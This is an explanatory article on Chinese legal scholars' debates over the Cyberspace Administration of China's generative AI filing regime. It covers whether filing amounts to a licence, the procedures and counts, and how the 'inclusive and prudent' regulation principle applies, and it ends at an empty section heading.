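# Chinese legal scholars' debates on China's generative AI filing regime

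## What the filing rules require and who is debating them

Companies that offer generative AI (tools that produce text, pictures, audio or video) to the public in China must in many cases put their services on record with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, which runs the system with its provincial offices. In this process, called *bei'an* (备案) and usually translated as "filing", a provider submits required information and the authority records it. Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether the authority may also refuse a filing, and therefore about whether filing is in substance a licence to operate. The debate concerns a few short provisions and an administrative practice that now goes well beyond their wording.

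### Article 17 and its trigger

The central rule is Article 17 of the CAC's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*). Seven departments issued the measures in July 2023, and they have been in force since 15 August 2023. Article 17 applies to generative AI services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity" (舆论属性或者社会动员能力). Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions". They must also file their algorithms and keep the filings up to date under an older set of rules on recommendation algorithms.

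The Interim Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. They exclude companies, universities and libraries that build or use a model without offering it to the public, a limit the drafters added between the April 2023 draft and the July text. What counts as "the public" is less clear. Xie and Zhao (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, a client note from the law firm Han Kun, warned that the authorities may well treat a tool sold only to businesses as a public service if a business customer offers it to its own customers, as with a customer-service bot. They thought the same of a test version with enough users, and of a product that merely wraps someone else's model.

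The trigger phrase is even vaguer. The Interim Measures do not define it, and neither do the two earlier CAC rules that use it, on recommendation algorithms and on "deep synthesis" (the official term for AI-generated or AI-altered media). Lawyers therefore borrow a definition from a 2018 rule of the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security on security assessments for internet services. Article 2 of that rule lists forums, blogs, microblogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, public accounts, short video, livestreaming, information sharing, mini-programs, and services that include such functions. It also covers any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can mobilise people for a particular activity.

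The 2018 definition was plainly written with social media in mind, and a chatbot that answers one person at a time fits neither branch neatly. In practice, this has not narrowed the filing duty much. Xie and Zhao advised reading the phrase broadly, since any service that is open to an unspecified audience or has a comment or posting function might qualify. Wang and Yang, in *AI合规实务文章系列(一)*, a note from another firm, Guantao, go slightly further, suggesting that providing information to the public may be enough. These practitioners read the phrase cautiously, because a lawyer who tells a client not to file risks being wrong. Still, the text gives providers little basis for a narrower reading.

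The phrase "relevant state provisions" also leaves the assessment unspecified. Under the 2018 rule, the provider assesses itself and is responsible for the result. It must carry out an assessment when it launches a service of the relevant kind, when new technology or a jump in user numbers changes the service's influence, when illegal content has spread despite its safeguards, or when the authorities require one in writing. Xie and Zhao reported that these self-assessments went mainly to the police, through a Ministry of Public Security platform, while the CAC and the industry ministry had their own assessment systems.

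The national cybersecurity standards committee added more detail in February 2024, when it published its Basic Security Requirements for generative AI services. Jia explains in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*, a policy brief from a Tsinghua University research centre, that the document sets out what providers should assess in the training data, the model and the safety measures around it. Jia adds that it is a technical document without binding force, and its effect depends on how regulators and companies use it.

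### Ten working days and thirty working days

Under Article 17, the filing itself follows the CAC's 2021 algorithm recommendation provisions (*互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定*), in force since 1 March 2022. Two of their articles matter most to the debate.

Article 24 requires a provider to file through the CAC's online system within ten working days of starting its service. The filing must include the provider's name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the information the provider proposes to make public. On this wording, a company may launch the service before filing.

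Under Article 25, the national or provincial cyberspace administration must put complete materials on record within thirty working days, issue a filing number and publish the filing. If the materials are incomplete, it must decline and tell the provider why within the same period. Completeness is the only test in the article, which sets no standard of safety or quality. Even in 2023, however, the process usually took two to three months, according to Xie and Zhao, because the authorities often asked companies to supplement their materials.

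### The three procedures in use

Providers now deal with three procedures, only the first of which is named in Article 17. The most detailed official description is the Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*.

Articles 24 and 25 set out the procedure for algorithm filing. It applies to recommendation services that meet the trigger phrase and, through later rules, to deep synthesis and generative AI services. Companies that supply the underlying technology for deep synthesis must also file. A company first files its own details through the CAC's online system, and can file the algorithm only after those details pass review. It submits a signed commitment, an account of how it organises responsibility for algorithm security, a self-assessment report and the text for publication. The public sees a filing number and a description of the algorithm's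 basic principles, operation, uses and purpose.

Large-model filing is a different matter. It is for generative AI services that meet the trigger phrase, and Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a practitioners' overview from 2026, describes filing and, where applicable, security assessment as steps to complete before launch. According to the Guangzhou guide, the provider works through these steps:

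1. It reports to the provincial cyberspace administration and obtains the filing form.
2. It prepares its materials against the form and a list of assessment points.
3. It runs its own assessment and sets up test accounts.
4. It hands the materials and accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and runs safety tests on the model. If the model passes, the office sends the case up to the national CAC; if not, the provider revises its documents or adjusts the model and tries again.
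6. The national CAC reviews the documents a second time and carries out a technical review of its own. A pass brings a filing number. A fail means starting the filing over.

A generative AI filing is much longer than an algorithm filing. It contains the security assessment report, the user agreement and privacy policy, the rules for labelling training data, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions used in the assessment. The provider must also explain where its training data come from and how it moderates content. Officials receive two kinds of test account, one with the provider's additional moderation and one without it, so they can see what the model produces on its own.

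None of this is in Article 17 or Article 25. The phrase "large model" does not appear in the Interim Measures, although both the CAC and the Guangzhou guide present the procedure as an application of them. Most of the legal argument starts from the fact that a provider with complete documents can still fail a technical test at either level.

Registration (*dengji*, 登记) is the lighter route, for public services that call an already filed model through an API (a programming interface) or by similar means. The provider submits most of the same materials but no security assessment report, and receives a "launch number" instead of a filing number. The official sources do not quite match on who decides. The undated Guangzhou guide describes one path to the national CAC for both filing and registration. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), dated 20 November, assigns registration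 to local cyberspace administrations. The CAC notice is the better guide to current practice because it has a date and comes from the national authority.

The CAC publishes a list of filed services on its website. A live app must display, in a prominent place or on its product page, the filed or registered service it uses, including the model's name and its filing or registration number.

### Counts and recent changes

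By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had completed registration, according to the CAC's notice. The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, as MLex reported in *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so the first ten months of 2026 added 497 filings and 520 registrations. In September and October there were 224 registrations and 133 filings, which suggests that more and more new products are built on models that someone else has already taken through the full filing procedure.

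These figures cover services and apps. The CAC lists filed algorithms separately, and adding the two sets would mix different things. The notice covers only completed cases and omits the numbers of applications, withdrawals and failures, so readers can't calculate from it how often the authorities reject providers.

The regime has also spread to new kinds of product. The filings of July and August 2026 included seven generative AI services that run on mobile phones, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The next notice included three more, along with one "anthropomorphic" service, a category for AI companions that simulate a personality. Separate rules for these companions took effect in July 2026. Legal 500 notes that they require a companion service to send a security assessment report to the provincial office after a major technical change, or when it reaches a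 size such as one million registered users.

Beijing has tried to speed up filing. City officials said in February 2026 that one-on-one guidance had cut the average filing time to two months, as GMT8 Press reported in *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

Enforcement has become stricter. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against unlawful AI applications, and missing filings were among its targets. The first phase dealt with more than 14,000 products, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), but that total covers every kind of violation and does not show how many providers had failed to file.

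### A departmental rule, and the law that is still missing

The Interim Measures are a departmental rule (部门规章), which ministries and similar bodies issue within their own fields. Departmental rules rank below both statutes, which the National People's Congress (NPC) or its Standing Committee passes, and administrative regulations (行政法规), which the State Council, China's cabinet, issues. Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, call the Interim Measures "administrative regulations", although in Chinese law that term refers to the State Council's regulations. (The second author is Lu Zhang, not the Zhang Linghan introduced below.) They also point out that Chinese lawmakers often use "interim" rules to test an approach before committing to a higher-level law.

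The low rank affects both penalties and licensing. Under Article 21 of the Interim Measures, authorities first apply the penalties in existing statutes. If no statute covers the violation, they can warn or publicly criticise the provider and order it to correct the problem. If it refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. Article 23 requires a provider to hold an administrative licence where a statute or administrative regulation demands one. A departmental rule cannot create such a licence by itself, so it matters a great deal whether filing works as one.

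In July 2026 the CAC published a draft revision of the Measures for Internet Information Services, a State Council regulation dating from 2000, and took comments until 2 August. The draft would require a security assessment of any internet service with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity, according to CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026). It would also add a section on services that use AI, according to Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026). The draft would raise the assessment duty to the level of a State Council regulation but keep the phrase that triggers it, which lawyers already struggle to interpret.

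China still has no general AI law, and the government has not published an official draft. The State Council put such a law on its legislative plan in June 2023, and its May 2026 plan again promised to accelerate comprehensive legislation. Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, repeated the promise on 3 November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The next day, the leaders of the NPC Standing Committee met to decide which drafts to put before the full committee. Xinhua's *十四届全国人大常委会举行第七十五次委员长会议* (2026) lists bills on public interest litigation, Antarctica, water and cross-border corruption, and an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, but no AI law.

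### The scholars and their journals

There is no official draft, so academics have written their own. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution that regularly takes part in lawmaking, released an early version of the Model Artificial Intelligence Law in August 2023. Zhou Hui, of the academy, leads the team behind it. Zhang Linghan, of the China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing, belongs to the group that published a rival Scholars' Draft in March 2024. Neither text has legal force. A team at Zhejiang University added another proposal in October 2026.

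Much of the debate over filing itself takes place in university journals of law and social science, often in articles by less prominent authors. Liu (2025), a master's student writing in the journal of an engineering college in Nanjing, finds in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* that disagreement over the legal nature of algorithm filing makes the rules harder to apply. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索*, published in a journal of the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, criticises the authorities for falling short in their own filing duties. It asks for confirmation that they must accept the materials providers submit and conduct a procedural review, though Article 25 has required them to record complete filings since 2022.

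## Is filing a licence in practice?

Chinese law requires filings for matters as different as food exports and homeowners' committees, but no legislation gives a general definition of filing. For *行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径* (2023), Wang Youhai searched a database in May 2022 and found about 110 statutes and 270 State Council regulations that deal with filing. Wang was then a doctoral student at the China University of Political Science and Law, and the article is not about AI. Writers on algorithm filing have taken most of their theories from the general literature on filing, some of it decades old, and these theories often fit the CAC's procedures only loosely.

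### Five theories of filing

The argument that filing is a licence rests on its effect on the market. A company submits details of itself, its algorithm and its product, the authority confirms them, and without that confirmation the product cannot go on sale. On this view, the word "filing" describes only the procedure's form. Liu Tianlong, whose 2025 survey sets out four theories, traces this one to two works that predate the CAC's algorithm rules. The first is a 1991 review of Chinese administrative law by Zhang Shangzhuo, which put filing in the same class as examination and approval. The second is a 2017 article by Zhang Bo on "licence-type filing".

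Other scholars see filing as an official confirmation (行政确认). In this view, the state publicly acknowledges something by recording it, so that other people know of it and respect it. Chen Wenqu and Zheng Ning argued this in 2009 about homeowners' committees, and Wang notes that courts have often treated the filings of such committees as confirmations. If the theory were applied to algorithms, users could take a published filing number as the state's recognition that the provider meets the filing requirements. Liu objects that officials check only the form of the documents, so they have little to confirm.

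The notification theory is the only one of the four for which Liu cites work on algorithms. Liu credits Yue Ping and Miao Yue (2021) with the claim that algorithm filing is a notification, not a licence, and cites Sun Qingbai (2020) for the point that the authority must therefore accept any filing that meets the requirements. Under this theory, filing only informs the state, so a provider cannot later argue that the regulator approved its algorithm and shares responsibility for any harm the algorithm caused. The theory fits the completeness test in Article 25 well.

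Liu prefers to call filing a factual act (事实行为), an administrative law term for official conduct that has practical effects but is not meant to change anyone's rights or duties. Zhu Zuixin and Liu Yunfu took this view of filing in general in 2012, as did Xu Jingbo in 2015. Officials collect documents and keep them for later checks. If they then punish the provider, it is the penalty that changes the provider's legal position, while the filing only supplied the information. Liu thinks "notification" understates what filing does, because it also helps officials supervise an algorithm from design to use.

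Wang rejects these labels and describes filing as an administrative act of no settled type (未型式化行政行为). Such an act has legal effects, but the law has not yet fixed its form as it has for licences and penalties. For Wang, the important difference is that a licence starts from a general prohibition, which the authority lifts for a particular applicant, while filing starts from a positive duty to inform and the person who owes that duty remains free to act.

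Wang objects to the factual-act theory, arguing that filing rules already have a legal effect because they oblige people to file and to keep meeting the requirements afterwards. Liu accepts that providers face legal liability if they fail to file or file dishonestly, so the objection has some force. A defender of the theory could still reply that the duty comes from the rule and that the official who records the filing adds nothing to it, but this reply works only if the official does nothing more than record.

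This list of camps omits two articles on algorithm filing, one by Zhang Jiyu (2023) and one by Xu Ke and Liu Chang (2022), both entitled *论算法备案制度* ("On the algorithm filing system"). Liu Tianlong cites Zhang for the point that algorithm filing is a kind of administrative filing, and Xu and Liu Chang on the overlap between companies that develop algorithms and companies that provide services with them. Neither point shows whether these scholars consider filing a licence.

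### What depends on the label

If filing is a licence in substance, the most serious consequence is that the CAC and the other ministries had no power to create it. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, only the national legislature and the State Council can create a licence at national level. A departmental rule such as the Interim Measures can fill in the details of a licence that higher law already established, but it cannot create a new one.

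Article 23 of the Interim Measures refers to licences required by statutes or administrative regulations, which is consistent with that limit. The article gives defenders of the regime only limited support. They can cite it as a sign that the drafters distinguished licences from the filings in Article 17, but the wording does not show how officials use the filing procedure in practice. Article 23 also suggests that the drafters knew a licence must be based on a statute or administrative regulation.

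Even if the procedure is called a filing, its legal basis is still in question. According to Wang, scholars agree that documents ranking below departmental rules cannot create filing duties, but they disagree about whether departmental rules can. Some argue that they can, because a filing does not affect substantive rights. Others object that a filing imposes a new duty. Wang takes the stricter view that every kind of filing, including simple notification, needs a basis in a statute or regulation.

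Much existing practice would fail that standard. Wang cites Zhang Hong's count that departmental rules were the source of about three-fifths of the filings that State Council bodies administer. Article 17 would also fail, unless a higher law already imposes the duty. The July 2026 draft revision of the State Council's internet regulation would help provide a higher legal basis for the security assessment, but a duty to undergo assessment is not itself a power to refuse a filing.

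Whether the procedure is labelled a filing or a licence also affects how officials should treat an individual case. A licensing authority may examine whether the applicant actually meets the legal conditions. In a filing, according to a 2016 Zhongshan court judgment that Wang quotes, the authority checks whether the documents are complete and in the required form, not whether they are true or lawful. Testing a model's safety goes well beyond this check of the documents.

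The time limits for licences and filings are similar. The Licensing Law normally allows 20 working days, with a possible extension of 10, and Article 25 allows 30 working days for a filing. But the Licensing Law does not count time spent on legally required testing and expert review, and the authority must tell the applicant in writing how long these will take. Article 25 does not provide for testing, so it allows no extra time for it.

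An authority that refuses a licence must give written reasons and tell the applicant how to challenge the decision. Article 25 also requires reasons, but only when the documents are incomplete. A company whose model fails a test needs to know which outputs were unacceptable and by what standard, but neither Article 17 nor Article 25 entitles it to that information.

The factual-act theory could hurt providers most when they go to court. If filing has no direct legal effect, a company will struggle to show that a refusal affected its rights. Wang would allow both administrative reconsideration (a review inside the government) and lawsuits, arguing that filing schemes with set procedures and deadlines have legal effects built into them. The courts have not settled the matter, and Wang found judgments that treat filings as factual acts, confirmations and registrations. The Supreme People's Court's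 list of administrative case types includes licences and confirmations but not filings, although judges often treat filing as a separate type.

### Launch, review and refusal

Whether the licence theory is right depends mainly on whether, in practice, a provider may launch before filing, whether officials review the substance of what it submits, and whether they can reject the filing.

For algorithm filing, Articles 24 and 25 favour the notification theory on all three points, since a company may launch before it files and the office may refuse a filing only if documents are missing. Xie and Zhao found that some of the documents have fairly substantive content, especially the self-assessment report and the account of how the company organises algorithm security. But the office can require substantive documents and still check only that none are missing.

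Pi, Li and Singh (2026) report in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* that some app stores have removed apps on regulators' instructions and now ask for an algorithm filing number before they list a new one. A developer that depends on such a store cannot launch first and then file within the ten working days that Article 24 allows.

Their study compares the Chinese system with the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which government bodies publish details of the algorithmic tools they use. They analysed public rules, official guidance, submission templates and the lists of filed algorithms that the CAC releases in batches as Word documents. By November 2025 the Chinese lists held 5,822 algorithm entries from 3,787 entities. About 76% of the entities had one entry, while Tencent had 33 and ByteDance 23. Generative AI services made up 67.3%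 of the entries, and technical support for generative AI another 20%.

These numbers show how far algorithm filing reaches, but because they cover only successful filings, they are little help in judging whether filing is a licence. Comparing the procedures is more useful. Pi and colleagues classify algorithm filing as a procedural check through an online system, and large-model filing as a substantive review with repeated consultations, testing and evaluation. Pi and colleagues find no explicit legal basis for the part of that review that takes place offline with local CAC offices.

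They also describe the whole Chinese system as "pre-market approval", which goes too far for algorithm filing, at least on the wording of Article 24. Their use of *beian* for both filing and registration blurs the differences between the procedures. They worked from public documents and could not observe how officials verify submissions or whether officials have the capacity to do so. The British comparison is still useful because it shows that registration can be compulsory without being an approval step. UK departments must register their tools, but nobody reviews the entries, and a department can use a tool that has no entry. The British register covers government bodies, not private companies, so it does not prove that the same arrangement would work for chatbots.

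The study also contains some support for the confirmation theory. Shenzhen has offered subsidies of up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, so a filing there can be worth money as a form of official recognition. But the subsidy comes from a separate local decision, so it does not show that the filing itself confers a legal status.

Large-model filing looks much more like a licence because it involves official tests before launch. Pi and colleagues describe a 2025 national standard on basic security requirements as the de facto benchmark for passing. They say the consequences of not filing can include blocked launches, takedowns, fines and, in extreme cases, criminal liability.

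This is close to what Wang calls licence-type filing, in which the authority reviews the substance beforehand and nobody may start the activity until the procedure is complete. Wang regards such filings as licences in practice and would either abolish them or turn them into proper licences by law. Zhou Hui's team tries to separate filings from licences with its negative list.

Defenders of large-model filing have two replies. The first is that the testing belongs to the security assessment in Article 17, and the filing merely records the result. But under the 2018 rule on security assessments, the provider assesses itself, which is weak support for a pass-or-fail decision by officials. The second is that Article 17 contains no sentence forbidding a launch before filing, and Wang treats such sentences as the sign of approval disguised as filing. But if officials enforce a prohibition in practice,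 its absence from the text weakens the officials' position, because they are restricting companies without a written rule.

A set of app removals in 2023 is poor evidence for the licence theory. On 31 July, a leading app store operator said it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. In a notice that Xie and Zhao quote without naming the store, it told developers that their apps lacked the licence needed to operate in China. The Interim Measures were not yet in force, and the operator relied on the earlier deep synthesis rules. It also named the industry ministry, not the CAC, as a source of the licence, so it may have had a telecoms permit in mind. The removals show that a developer without a permit could lose access to the market, but not that the CAC regarded filing as a licence.

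Much of the doctrinal argument therefore concerns algorithm filing, the procedure that the licence theory fits least well. Liu writes about providers of algorithm recommendation services and mentions the published list of filed generative AI services only in passing. The finding that officials check only the form of a filing may be right for algorithms, but it cannot be extended to generative AI filing, where officials test the model.

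### Liu's case for prior approval

Liu's own proposals show how hard it is to separate filing from licensing. Liu rejects the licence theory partly because a licence would create a barrier to entry and hold back technology. But a few paragraphs later, Liu calls for "strict" review and "hard approval" (硬性批准) before a service starts, because acting afterwards might be too late to contain the risks. Liu would also require an outright "algorithm licence" for some uses of generative AI, such as film-making and art editing, and for algorithms that nobody can adequately explain.

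Read charitably, Liu is describing the present law in the first passage and proposing a different one in the second. Filing today would be a factual act, and a reformed filing would include approval. But the objection that licensing creates a barrier to entry applies equally to the reform. Liu also says that Articles 24 and 25 already support prior review. However, the time limit in Article 24 starts when the service begins, which counts against that claim. Liu does not say which legal instrument would create the new approval power, although on the licence theory that is the first thing one would need to know.

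The choice of film-making is also odd. Liu recommends elsewhere that the duty to file depend on risk, the connection with the public interest, how explainable the algorithm is and the company's own compliance. These factors do not obviously justify requiring a licence for an AI film editor but only a filing for a widely used chatbot.

### Repairing the procedure

Scholars who would keep filing have proposed reforms. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* recommends flexible filing periods, separate review standards for different classes of algorithm, and rules on what authorities must tell a provider when its documents need correcting. After filing, officials would rely on remote inspections, random checks and closer supervision of companies with a poor credit rating for compliance. Agencies would share filing information, and trustworthy companies could use a notification-and-commitment procedure (告知承诺制),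 in which the authority states the requirements and the company promises to meet them.

Liu focuses on making the filing process more public. Liu proposes that the CAC announce the conditions, procedure and time limits in advance, and that a list specify the state secrets, trade secrets and private information that providers need not publish. The public could report problems with filed algorithms. These changes would make the register more useful to outsiders, who now see little more than general descriptions, but would do little for a company waiting for a decision.

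For that company, Wang's proposals matter more. Officials would have to publish the legal basis of a filing requirement, hear the applicant and explain any refusal. They would be liable for delaying a filing or adding their own conditions. Wang also wants a general regulation on administrative filing in the long run. Applied to large models, these duties would at least force officials to state which standard a model had failed, but they would not give officials a legal power to refuse if they lacked one.

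There is also a case for using filing less. Xu Xiaoming's *行政备案适用范围的法律规制* (2024) warns that excessive filing can make it too easy to enter a market, make regulators passive and weaken their authority. Xu would limit where the state may use filing, with risk control as one of the tests. Wang similarly thinks filing works best where information is easy to provide and later supervision is well developed, and cites China's pilot carbon markets as a case where a licence would have been safer. Neither is writing about AI, but if the CAC believes some models are too dangerous to launch untested, their reasoning supports asking the legislature or the State Council to create a licence, with the conditions and remedies that come with one.

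## What "inclusive and prudent" regulation asks of filing

"Inclusive and prudent" regulation (包容审慎监管) is the standard phrase in Chinese policy for giving new industries room to grow while guarding against serious risk. Nearly every Chinese scholar who writes about AI law accepts this principle, including those who want lighter filing requirements and those who put safety first. They disagree about what it requires when a particular model is waiting to launch.

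### A principle made for new industries

The phrase "inclusive and prudent" predates China's rules on generative AI. Since 1 January 2020, Article 55 of the State Council's regulation on the business environment has required government bodies to apply inclusive and prudent regulation to new technologies, industries and business models. The phrase also appeared in the Communist Party's plan for the rule of law in January 2021 and in the 14th Five-Year Plan that March. Liu Quan (2022), in *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑*, explains the principle as a moving balance between efficiency and safety, in which new kinds of business get time to develop and room to make mistakes, and the state intervenes when and as far as the risk to the public requires.

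Policy toward China's internet platforms has changed considerably under the phrase "inclusive and prudent." Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, links the phrase to the years before 2020, when the authorities brought almost no antitrust cases against the big platforms. Priorities changed at the end of 2020. Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan faced heavy enforcement in 2021, and the Five-Year Plan endorsed inclusive and prudent regulation in the middle of that campaign. By 2022, with the economy weakening, the pressure had eased again.

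Article 3 of the Interim Measures applies the "inclusive and prudent" principle to generative AI services, together with "classified and graded" supervision (分类分级监管), which means sorting services by type and level of risk and regulating each group accordingly. Under Article 16, the responsible departments write the sorting rules. *人工智能去风险原则下的分级治理* (2024) finds that China has the beginnings of this approach but no specific rules for implementing it. Whether a service must file therefore depends mostly on the trigger phrase in Article 17, which concerns influence on public opinion and is a poor measure of other risks.

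### What changed between April and July 2023

The CAC's draft of the measures, published on 11 April 2023, did not include the words "inclusive and prudent". The July text added them, along with many concessions to industry. Cai Peng (2023) of the law firm Zhong Lun compares the two versions article by article in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*.

| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No exclusion | Excluded if the public is not offered the service |
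| Security assessment | Every provider, before serving the public | Services that meet the trigger phrase |
| Training data | Provider must guarantee truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Provider must take effective measures to improve them |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Unlawful output | Retraining within three months to stop a repeat | Retraining and a report to the authorities, with no fixed deadline |
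| Fines under the measures themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

How much the July text changed by excluding research and internal use depends on how one reads the draft. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, translate its Article 2 as covering research, development and use of generative AI products as well as services for the public. Kawashima reads the same sentence as covering development and use only where they lead to a public service. The exclusion freed a whole class of activity from the rules if the first reading is right, but mainly clarified their scope if Kawashima's is.

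Companies cared about that doubt. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) of Han Kun, in *平衡与发展*, thought the exclusion greatly reduced the compliance burden during research and reassured businesses that wanted generative AI only for their own staff. But a company building a model for the public must still follow Articles 7 and 8 on training data and labelling, and account for both when it files.

The filing rule itself also changed. Article 6 of the draft required providers to submit a security assessment to the CAC *before* offering a service to the public. Article 17 of the final text limits this duty to services that meet the trigger phrase, a change Duan and colleagues welcomed. It also requires providers to "carry out" an assessment, without mentioning submission to the CAC, and omits the word "before". The 2018 rule on self-assessments may restore some of the timing requirement, but it does not restore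 an official assessment. Large-model filing, which involves official tests before launch, is therefore closer to the draft rule than to the final one.

Kawashima suspects that AI developers and other ministries pushed back against a draft that the CAC had issued alone. The evidence is circumstantial. Six more departments joined in issuing the final text, which gained a clause on their powers. The Party leadership's role is easier to establish. On 28 April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to developing general-purpose AI, creating an environment for innovation and preventing risk, in that order. The official Q&A on the measures lists this statement first among the reasons for issuing them.

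Other parts of the measures stayed strict. Providers must still uphold "socialist core values" and take responsibility for content. Kawashima adds that, under the technical requirements of February 2024, they may not train on a data source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. The drafters mostly relaxed demands that developers could not meet, such as guaranteed accuracy, and kept those that concern political control, so "inclusive" regulation in 2023 allowed for factual errors far more than for politically sensitive output.

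### Four readings of the principle

*人工智能法*, a 2024 forum by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues in a Beihang University journal, includes several of the main positions. Zhang Linghan starts from international competition, in which China is a "leading pursuer", and quotes the line "not developing is the greatest insecurity" from a People's Daily report on a meeting between Premier Li Qiang and German business leaders. If falling behind is a security risk, delaying a launch also carries a security risk, and a regulator cannot treat delay as the safe choice.

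Zhang would therefore reduce the duties of most developers and providers, and reserve special ones for what the Scholars' Draft calls critical AI. The authorities would keep reassessing each system's grade as the technology and its uses change. Zhang calls this "agile governance" (敏捷治理), meaning regulation that adjusts in short steps instead of waiting for a complete set of rules. Zhang does not discuss filing in the contribution, but a single demanding procedure for every chatbot with public reach would be hard to reconcile with this graded approach.

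Yang Jianjun, of the Northwest University of Political Science and Law, sees safety as the precondition for AI's long-term development. Yang wants the future AI law to list safety among its purposes, adopt "safe and accountable" as a basic principle and reflect the idea in every chapter. But Yang warns that overly harsh controls could stifle the technology. The duties Yang lists include risk assessment, disclosure of risks, incident reports and emergency measures. None of these requires officials to test a model before release, so giving safety more weight does not by itself justify large-model filing.

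Xu and Zhang (2024), in *人工智能立法*, worry more that safety arguments will be applied too broadly. They propose a clear safety floor to stop this "over-securitisation" (泛安全化) from harming industry. Yang would probably accept a floor, but would be unlikely to agree that safety stops mattering once a company has reached it.

Cheng Ying, a senior engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, deals most directly with the daily work of filing. At a conference in April 2023, according to Kawashima, Cheng criticised the draft's blanket demand for truthful data and output as partly at odds with how generative AI works. A year later, in the forum, Cheng argued that equal treatment in law can give large companies a competitive advantage, because small ones lack data, staff and knowledge of the rules. Cheng therefore argued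 that the AI law should simplify filing for small and medium-sized firms and ask them for fewer items of information.

Cheng refers to survey findings on small firms but gives no figures. The proposal is also weak because a company's size is a poor guide to what its model can do. Small firms that build on another company's filed model can already use registration, so Cheng's reform would matter most to small firms that train their own models. Officials might have good reason to look closely at those firms.

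Cheng's complaint about overlapping reviews is stronger. Companies told Cheng's institute that they struggle to separate the assessment of large models from ethics review. Under rules that Kawashima describes, research on algorithm models able to mobilise public opinion has needed a second ethics review by experts since December 2023. A chatbot developer may go through that review while building the model, then a security assessment and filing when launching it. Cheng wants one assessment system and a clear answer about who runs it. This would save companies work without lowering any safety standard, and it is hard to see why even a cautious regulator would object.

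In *大模型时代生成式人工智能治理的逻辑更新与回应路径*, Qin Ruibiao (2024) questions the Interim Measures' reliance on risk grades, platform responsibility and algorithmic transparency, arguing that all three took shape around an older kind of AI. A regulator can grade the risk of a system that recommends videos because its use is known, but a large model is general, can develop abilities that nobody planned, and may end up inside many different products. Qin proposes "layered" and agile governance, and would extend responsibility to more of the companies in the supply chain.

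This also complicates Zhang's plan. Revising the grades more often helps little if one model belongs in several grades, unless the grade depends on what the model can do. The regime already has a rough form of layering, since models are filed and the apps built on them are registered.

### Before release or afterwards

The Collingridge dilemma underlies these readings. A technology is easiest to steer early on, when its effects are hard to foresee, and is hard to change by the time they are clear. *何以破解生成式人工智能监管的科林格里奇困境* (2025), in the journal of Xihua University, applies the dilemma to generative AI and finds that regulation moves too slowly for the technology and that traditional tools fail to predict its risks.

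Uncertainty about what a model will do can be used to argue for testing it before millions of people use it. It can also be used to argue for supervising the model after release, because officials who do not know what to test for may learn more by watching it in use. The Interim Measures provide for such supervision by allowing users to complain and officials to inspect the service, and by requiring providers to correct unlawful output.

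Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue, also in the Beihang forum, doubt that the uncertainty is still so great. They argue that the risks of generative AI have settled into familiar types and that legal scholars focus too much on preventing them and too little on encouraging innovation. Models have become far more capable since they wrote this in May 2024, so the argument is weaker now. Even then, it was at least as good a reason to have a clear list of tests as to have none.

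If a regulator holds back a model that would have done no serious harm, the company loses time and money, and users lose a service they may never hear about. If it lets through a model that does serious harm, the loss falls on the people whom the model misleads or defames, or whose data it leaks. A regulator that prefers to correct mistakes afterwards is therefore also choosing to put more of the risk on those people.

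In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Angela Huyue Zhang thinks the Chinese public bears too much of the risk. Zhang argues that the Interim Measures offer people little protection and serve mainly to signal support for growth, and that leniency could let regulation fall so far behind that accidents follow. The state also invests in AI companies, supplies their data and buys from them, which weakens its commitment to strict rules. This account usefully corrects descriptions of the regime as simply restrictive. But Zhang also calls the security assessment before launch a licensing requirement, and the regime is not lenient for a company that cannot launch without passing it.

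Scholars who favour development also want to limit liability. Zhang Linghan would exempt those who comply with the rules from some administrative and criminal liability. Cheng argues that the law puts too much responsibility on service providers, who often have little control over the underlying model, and would divide responsibility between them and the model's developer. Neither proposal guarantees compensation for people harmed by a compliant service. *赋能型人工智能治理的理念确立与机制构建* (2024) addresses that problem more directly by combining a legal "safe harbour" for companies with AI safety insurance, which could spread the losses.

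### Can the principle decide a case?

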